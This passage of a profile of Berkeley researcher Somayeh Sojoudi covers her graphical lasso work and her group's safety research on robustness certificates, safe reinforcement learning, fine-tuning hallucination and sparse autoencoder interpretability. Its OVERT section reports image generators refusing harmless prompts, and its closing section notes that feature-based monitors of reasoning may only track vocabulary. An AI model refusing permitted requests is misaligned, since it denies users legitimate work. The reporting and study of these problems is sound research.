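These figures measure agreement between the methods, but both methods can make the same mistake. Suppose four regions form a chain, with correlations of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 between neighbors. Regions 1 and 3 have a correlation of 0.81 through region 2, which is higher than the direct correlation of 0.3 between regions 3 and 4. If we ask for three connections, thresholding connects 1 to 3 and misses the connection from 3 to 4. The optimality conditions imply that the graphical lasso does the same for every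 positive $\alpha$ that gives three connections.

### An explicit formula

Salar Fattahi, a doctoral student in industrial engineering at Berkeley, worked with Sojoudi on conditions that one can check from the data alone. Take variables with a variance of 1, drop all correlations of size $\alpha$ or less, and move the others towards zero by $\alpha$ to get new values $r_{ij}$. Fattahi and Sojoudi assume that the remaining connections form no loops, that the matrix with ones on the diagonal and $r_{ij}$ elsewhere is positive definite, and that

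$$\max r_{ij}^2\le\min\,(\alpha-|\Sigma_{ij}|),$$

where the minimum is over the dropped pairs. Thresholding then finds the same connections as the graphical lasso, and a formula gives the full solution without any search:

$$S_{ij}=\frac{-r_{ij}}{1-r_{ij}^2},\qquad S_{ii}=1+\sum_m\frac{r_{im}^2}{1-r_{im}^2}.$$

Without loops, the solution's correlation between two variables that are not directly connected is the product of the $r$ values on the path between them, so it is at most the largest $r^2$. The inequality keeps this correlation within $\alpha$ of the measured one.

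The three-region example passes with $\alpha=0.3$. Both direct correlations shrink to 0.2, and $0.2^2=0.04$ is less than $0.3-0.25=0.05$. The formula gives $S_{12}\approx-0.21$, while the true entry is −0.67. The connection is right but its strength is far too low. The penalty causes this, so solving the graphical lasso in full would give the same number.

If there are loops, the formula is approximate, but its error shrinks exponentially as the shortest loop gets longer. In a test on single loops, the error was below one in a million for loops of at least six connections.

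The formula is also fast. On simulated data with 20,000 variables, it took 39 seconds on a laptop, while QUIC, a leading solver for the graphical lasso, took 1,267. With 80,000 variables, it took 1,450 seconds (about 24 minutes), and the other methods failed to converge within four hours. It recovered nearly every true connection in that test, but the test used 20,000 samples. On a smaller problem with 2,000 variables and 1,000 samples, it found only 59% of the connections, the same share as the graphical lasso.

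The shortcut needs a heavy penalty when most variables rise and fall together. For traffic at 1,049 measuring stations on California freeways, the two methods gave almost the same graph only when $\alpha$ was above 0.97. Fattahi and Sojoudi also caution that their results may not apply when there are many samples, because the penalty should then be close to zero.

Thresholding real data usually leaves loops in the network. In *Large-Scale Sparse Inverse Covariance Estimation via Thresholding and Max-Det Matrix Completion*, Zhang, Fattahi and Sojoudi (2018) used thresholding to find the connections, then calculated their strengths numerically. They filled in the dropped entries of the covariance matrix to make its determinant as large as possible, which makes the inverse zero there. If the network is sparse enough, the computing time grows roughly in proportion to the number of variables.

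On an artificial problem with 200,000 variables, this second step took less than 33 minutes on a laptop. The largest test of the whole procedure used a real-life network with 201,062 variables and took about 67 minutes. The measurements were simulated, and the algorithm started with a list of pairs that might be connected and had to find the roughly 30% that were not.

Sojoudi's paper with Fattahi won the applied track of the 2018 data mining best paper contest, as INFORMS's *2018 Best Paper Awards* confirms. Her 2016 article has a similar title but is a different paper. The contest received 66 submissions, 39 of them in the applied track, according to an INFORMS newsletter (2018).

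### The Berkeley appointment

It is unclear when Sojoudi became an assistant professor. It may have been in July 2017, but her 2016 article already lists Berkeley's Department of Electrical Engineering and Computer Sciences as her affiliation. By autumn 2018, she was an assistant professor there and in Mechanical Engineering, according to the speaker biography in Sonoma State University's *Learning Large Scale Sparse Graphical Models*. An older IEEE Systems Council profile also lists her as a faculty member of the Tsinghua-Berkeley Shenzhen Institute, which Berkeley set up with Tsinghua University in China, but the council's current profile does not.

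In 2020 she told Glazer that she was co-teaching a graduate course on convex optimization and also taught an undergraduate course on feedback control. She was an assistant professor then and was later promoted to associate professor, the rank given in her current IEEE Systems Council profile.

### Honors and professional roles

Besides her INFORMS prizes, Sojoudi has won two US federal awards for early-career researchers, the National Science Foundation's CAREER Award and the Office of Naval Research's Young Investigator Award. The IEEE Systems Council doesn't give years for them. Its older profile of her, which mentions a 2020 conference, lists neither award, so she probably received both after that. She also won a "Best-of-the-Best" conference paper award at a general meeting of the IEEE Power & Energy Society.

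She has been a Distinguished Lecturer of the IEEE Systems Council since 2022. Her term was due to end in 2024 but now runs until 2027. The council also put her forward as a 2026 IEEE Fellow, with the citation "for contributions to optimization and learning techniques for complex systems". The IEEE limits each year's new Fellows to 0.1% of its higher-grade members, according to IEEE PES's *PES Members elected to the IEEE Fellows Class of 2026*.

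Sojoudi has been an associate editor of *Systems & Control Letters*, *IEEE Access*, *IEEE Transactions on Smart Grid* and *IEEE Open Journal of Control Systems*. She has also been a senior associate editor of *IEEE Systems Journal*; the biography in her IEEE Systems Council profile describes that post as current, but the list of positions below it marks it as past. She has served on the conference editorial board of the IEEE Control Systems Society. In machine learning, she has overseen the review of groups of papers as an area chair for the NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR conferences, and has been a senior program committee member for AAAI. She chaired the IEEE Systems Council's Women in Systems Engineering committee in 2025 and remains a member.

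## What does her research group do on the safety of AI systems?

In early 2020, Sojoudi told Glazer that her group had six PhD students and two postdocs, and that another postdoc had left the previous autumn for a faculty job at Columbia. The group worked mostly on non-convex optimization, with applications from power systems to machine learning. Brendon Anderson, Samuel Pfrommer and Yatong Bai, all doctoral researchers at Berkeley, became her main co-authors on the safety of AI systems.

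Anderson finished his PhD in mechanical engineering with a dissertation on guarantees for machine learning, *Provably Robust Machine Learning through Structure-Aware Computation* (Anderson, 2024). Sojoudi chaired his dissertation committee, and Lavaei was a member. That September, Anderson became an assistant professor of mechanical engineering at California Polytechnic State University, where he still works on safety guarantees, according to Villanueva's *CENG Faculty Spotlight*.

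Bai started at Berkeley in 2020 and finished with *Efficient and Reliable Optimization for Deep Learning and Media Generation* (Bai, 2025), also under Sojoudi. Several of the papers Bai lists with her are about making classifiers resist attacks without losing accuracy on ordinary inputs. Others have little to do with safety, such as one on a method that makes text-to-audio generation up to 400 times faster. Pfrommer's papers with Sojoudi, which dblp's *Samuel Pfrommer* lists up to 2024, range from certified robustness to the manipulation of rankings in conversational search engines.

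Sojoudi has explained in two interviews why she wants reliable methods for transport and energy. She told Glazer that cities will have more and more sensors and make many decisions in real time, so they will depend heavily on computational tools. She gave almost the same account to the IEEE Systems Council. She didn't discuss catastrophic risks from AI or AI regulation in either interview, and she spoke to Glazer more than four years before the group's papers on large language models.

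### Why a safe network can fail a safety test

Changes to an image that are too small for a person to notice can make a neural network misclassify it. Engineers can search for such changes, but failing to find any doesn't prove that none exist. A robustness certificate is a proof that no change to an input within a stated range can alter a model's output in a stated way.

Suppose a car's camera feeds a network whose output $g(x)$ is zero or more when it detects a pedestrian. Let $X$ be the set of all slightly altered versions of one image of a pedestrian. The network is robust on that image if the minimum of $g$ over $X$ is at least zero. Finding this minimum is generally a non-convex problem, so researchers often use a convex relaxation to get a lower bound.

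The relaxation doesn't have to be exact. If the true minimum is 0.3, a bound of 0.1 is enough to prove that the network is robust. But a bound below zero is inconclusive, because the network could be unsafe or the relaxation could be too loose.

A very small network shows how this happens. Most of the group's work on certificates concerns ReLU networks, whose units output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Take two such units and combine them as

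$$g(x)=0.2+\max(0,x)-\max(0,x-0.5),$$

with $x$ between −1 and 1. The output is 0.2 for negative $x$, climbs to 0.7 at $x=0.5$ and stays there, so it never falls below 0.2.

A common relaxation treats each unit separately and lets it output anything between its true value and the straight line that joins its values at the two ends of the range. At $x=0$ the second unit outputs 0, but its line runs from 0 to 0.5 and passes through 0.25. The relaxation therefore allows a total of 0.2 − 0.25 = −0.05, so it cannot certify the network even though the network is safe.

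This looseness tends to grow with the size of the network, as Anderson, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2023) note in *Tight Certified Robustness via Min-Max Representations of ReLU Neural Networks*. Branch-and-bound methods avoid it by splitting the problem into cases until the answer is exact, but their running time can grow exponentially.

### An exact certificate

Anderson and colleagues instead write the network in a different form. A ReLU network is made of flat pieces, and they show that it always equals a minimum of maxima of affine functions (linear functions plus a constant):

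$$g(x)=\min_i\,\max_j\,(a_{ij}^\top x+b_{ij}).$$

The small network above, for example, is the minimum of $\max(0.2,\,x+0.2)$ and the constant 0.7. Both functions are convex, so the non-convexity comes entirely from taking the minimum.

They then replace the single input $x$ with a probability distribution over inputs and minimise the average output. The new problem is convex because the average is linear in the probabilities. It relaxes the original problem, which allows only distributions that put all their weight on one input. But an average can't be lower than the smallest value being averaged, so the relaxation is exact. For the same reason, if the best distribution spreads its weight over several inputs, each of them must be a worst-case attack.

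A computer can't search the distributions directly because there are infinitely many. Anderson and colleagues use a result from distributionally robust optimization, the study of decisions under uncertain probabilities, to show that one input for each maximum is enough. The computer then only has to choose those inputs and their weights, which is an ordinary convex problem. In the small example, it puts all the weight on the first maximum, at some $x\le0$, and returns the true minimum of 0.2.

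The proof requires $X$ to be convex and bounded, and the dual problem (a companion problem that bounds the original problem's optimal value) must have a solution that satisfies every nonlinear constraint without reaching its limit. To solve the dual efficiently, the researchers also assume that every affine function is the largest in its group for at least one input. A computer can check this, and deleting any function that fails the check leaves the network's output unchanged.

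A simpler way to get the same number is to minimise each maximum over $X$ separately and keep the lowest result, which takes one convex problem per maximum. So a network in min-max form with few pieces is easy to certify, but getting it into that form is hard. The theorem shows that the form exists but not that it is small, and Anderson and colleagues left efficient conversion to future work. In their experiments they trained functions in min-max form from the start, so they didn't show that the method can certify an existing large network.

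The first experiment simulates two cars approaching an intersection. A learned controller drives one of them. It uses 10 maxima of 10 affine functions each and was trained on 500 trajectories from a hand-written expert. Anderson and colleagues certified that, within a given range of positions and speeds, the controller brakes whenever the other car is approaching or inside the intersection. This doesn't rule out a collision, because a car can brake and still not stop in time.

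In the second experiment, the networks had to tell 3s from 8s in MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits. The certificate covers only attacks that make a 3 look like an 8. Anderson and colleagues compared a min-max network with a standard ReLU network of similar accuracy, which they checked with α,β-CROWN, a leading branch-and-bound verifier. The min-max network was certifiably robust to larger changes, and each check took 0.48 seconds on average, compared with 3.67 seconds for the ReLU network.

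That comparison involves two different networks as well as two verifiers. The standard network had a single hidden layer of 100 units and was trained with attacks of up to 0.3 per pixel, while the min-max network was trained with attacks of up to 0.05. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the gain in robustness comes from the certificate. Both networks are also tiny compared with modern image classifiers.

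### Learning to control without crashing

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error, which is a problem if an error can destroy the machine. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Chance-constrained Model Predictive Control* (2021), Pfrommer, Gautam and colleagues add a "safety guide" to the training. Sojoudi is the last of the four authors.

At each step, the learning controller proposes a normal distribution over possible actions. The guide uses a model of the system to predict the next several states and searches for the closest distribution that keeps the chance of an unsafe state below $\varepsilon$ at each of those steps. The last predicted state must also be in a region where the system can stay safe indefinitely, again with a chance of failure below $\varepsilon$. If the proposal meets these conditions, the guide does not change it.

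The guide can do this quickly because the search is a convex problem. Suppose four limits define the safe states and $\varepsilon$ is 1%. The guide allows each limit a 0.25% chance of violation, so the predicted average state has to stay about 2.8 standard deviations inside each limit. This margin is stricter than necessary, since a single state can break more than one limit.

Pfrommer and colleagues prove that the expected number of unsafe states over $T$ training steps is at most $\varepsilon T$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1%, that still allows an average of up to 1,000 unsafe states in a million steps. In experiments with a simulated four-rotor drone, they shrank the safe region slightly to leave a margin, and they report no violations in a million training steps.

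The guarantee assumes that the system is linear and that the guide has the system's exact equations. The simulation met the first condition by using a linearized quadrotor, but a real drone is nonlinear and exposed to wind.

Running the guide takes a lot of computing, so Pfrommer and colleagues also wanted to remove it after training. They penalise the controller whenever the guide has to change its proposal, and they prove that the best controller under this penalty is safe without the guide. However, training may not find the best controller, and the theorem doesn't cover any others.

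### Why language models learn false connections

Since 2024, Sojoudi has also worked on large generative models. Her papers on them include some theorems about simplified models, but the findings on real systems come from experiments.

*Generalization or Hallucination?* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when a language model learns new facts through fine-tuning (further training on a small data set). Sojoudi is the fifth of eight authors, all at Berkeley, including Michael Jordan and Stuart Russell. A model that learns that Raul lives in Paris may correctly infer that he speaks French. But if other people in the training data live in Paris and code in Java, it may also infer that Raul codes in Java. The paper examines whether both inferences come from the same mechanism.

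They invented people and gave each a fact, such as a city, and an implication, such as a language. They gave the models everyone's fact but the implication for only 20% of people, then tested whether the models could predict the remaining implications. The score is the average rank of the expected answer among five facts and five implications. A score of 0 means the model always ranked the expected answer first.

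Five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters scored between 0 and 0.13 on real pairs of cities and languages, and between 0.15 and 4.55 on four sets of arbitrary pairs, such as sports with types of music. Guessing among all ten candidates would give a score of 4.5, and a model that had learned to answer with a type of music, but guessed which one, would score about 2. Of the 20 scores on arbitrary pairs, 17 are below 2 and 10 are below 1, so the models usually learned the false connections. But Qwen-2-7B scored 4.55 and 3.63 on two of the sets.

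Calling this hallucination is a little harsh, because the arbitrary connections held for every training example and nothing in that data indicated they were coincidences. Still, the results show that a few examples are enough to cause it, in some cases four people per pair.

To explain the effect, Huang and colleagues studied a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) with one layer. It learned the task when its output and value matrices were separate, but not when a single matrix replaced their product, even though both versions process the input in the same way. The researchers attribute this difference to gradient descent, the usual training method, which tends toward a product with a small nuclear norm (the sum of its singular values) when the matrices are separate.

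A two-by-two table shows why this matters:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&?\end{pmatrix}$$

In this example, a matrix has rows for Alice and Raul and columns for "lives in Paris" and "speaks French". Every entry is 1, for true, except the unknown entry for whether Raul speaks French. Filling it with 1 gives a nuclear norm of 2, while 0 gives about 2.24, so a method that favours a small nuclear norm would fill in 1, implying that he speaks French. Minimising the sum of the squared entries would instead give 0, with no such inference. The numbers would be the same if the second column were "codes in Java", so favouring a small norm can't distinguish a real connection from a coincidence. Applying this analysis of one layer to the much larger models in the experiments is still an extrapolation.

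### Image generators that refuse harmless requests

A certificate concerns a model that should keep giving the same answer, whereas an image generator should refuse some requests and accept others that use nearly the same words. In *OVERT* (2025), Cheng, Huang and colleagues measured how often image generators refuse requests that only look harmful, such as a picture of fireworks destroying buildings in the video game Minecraft. Sojoudi is the fourth of seven authors.

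The benchmark has 4,600 harmless prompts in nine categories, including privacy, violence and copyright, and 1,785 harmful ones. The language model Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote the prompts and filtered harmful ones out of the harmless set. People who checked samples from each category agreed that over 92% of the prompts it had labeled harmless were harmless. Cheng and colleagues then tested image generators on 1,800 of the harmless prompts and on the harmful ones. They counted a response to a harmful prompt as safe if the generator refused or if at least two of three AI models classified the image as harmless.

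| System | Refusals of harmless prompts | Refusals of harmful prompts | Safe responses to harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3 (web) | 51.7% | 76.3% | 82.5% |
| FLUX1.1 Pro | 35.9% | 54.6% | 62.2% |
| Imagen 3 | 29.1% | 48.6% | 57.5% |
| DALL-E 3 (API) | 18.5% | 57.2% | 67.4% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 2.0% | 3.0% | 19.5% |

Ordinary users would probably see fewer refusals of harmless prompts than this, because Cheng and colleagues chose prompts for the benchmark that another model, Chameleon-7B, tended to refuse.

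They found a rank correlation of 0.898 between safety and over-refusal, which they describe as a fundamental trade-off. But DALL-E 3's API refused fewer harmless prompts than Imagen 3 or FLUX1.1 Pro and responded safely to more harmful ones, so it should be possible to improve at least those two systems on both measures at once.

Some refusals make little sense as a safety policy. In the category of illegal activities, the web version of DALL-E 3 refused 74% of harmless prompts but only 67% of harmful ones. One system refused a request for a video game scene about planning heroin smuggling routes but accepted a request for a realistic picture of people doing the same thing. Rewording the harmless prompts in this category cut the web version's refusal rate to 3%, but only 44% of the reworded prompts kept their original meaning.

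### Testing claims about what happens inside a model

The group's most recent work on language models is about interpretability, the attempt to explain a model's behavior from its internal activity. A popular tool is the sparse autoencoder, which breaks that activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers then try to describe in words what each feature responds to, often using another language model.

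Descriptions of what a sparse autoencoder feature responds to tend to be too broad. If a feature responds only to dogs but is described as "animals", a test sentence about cats will expose the mistake, but one about tax law won't. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) therefore test descriptions on sentences that closely resemble the ones that activate the feature. They also break each description into components and refine it over several rounds, which they report improves its quality.

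A year later, George Ma and Sojoudi applied the same idea to a stronger claim, that some features represent reasoning. Earlier researchers had looked for features that are much more active on step-by-step solutions than on other text. But those solutions also contain many words like "wait" and "therefore", so the features might only be detecting vocabulary. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, tested this in 22 configurations of models, layers and data sets. Sojoudi is the last of four authors, and the paper appeared at the ICML conference as *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*

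They first give a theoretical reason to expect the problem. In their simplified model, reasoning text produces one signal that is always the same, such as the word "wait", and another that varies with the wording and is spread over many directions. Training penalizes a sparse autoencoder for every direction it uses, so it drops small contributions. Suppose both signals have strength 1, the second is spread over 100 directions, and the penalty subtracts 0.2 from each contribution. The first signal keeps a strength of 0.8. The second has a typical size of 0.1 in each direction, and by their theorem, on average at most about 5% of its energy survives.

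In each configuration, Ma and colleagues took the 100 features that best separated reasoning from other text. They then inserted a few of the words most associated with each feature into text without reasoning, which activated between 45% and 90% of the features. For the remaining features that they analyzed, a language model wrote counterexamples, and no feature passed all the tests. The counterexamples included texts without reasoning that activated the feature, such as a complaint about a noisy coffee machine, and reworded solutions that didn't activate it.

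Ma and colleagues set a strict standard, under which a feature had to respond to reasoning but not to words that merely go with it, and had to stay active when the wording changed. They also tried several ways of inserting words and classified each feature by the strongest effect, which made it easier for a feature to count as a word detector. They tested features one at a time, so a model could still represent reasoning through many features together. Even so, anyone who uses one of these features to monitor whether a model is reasoning may mostly be monitoring the words it uses.
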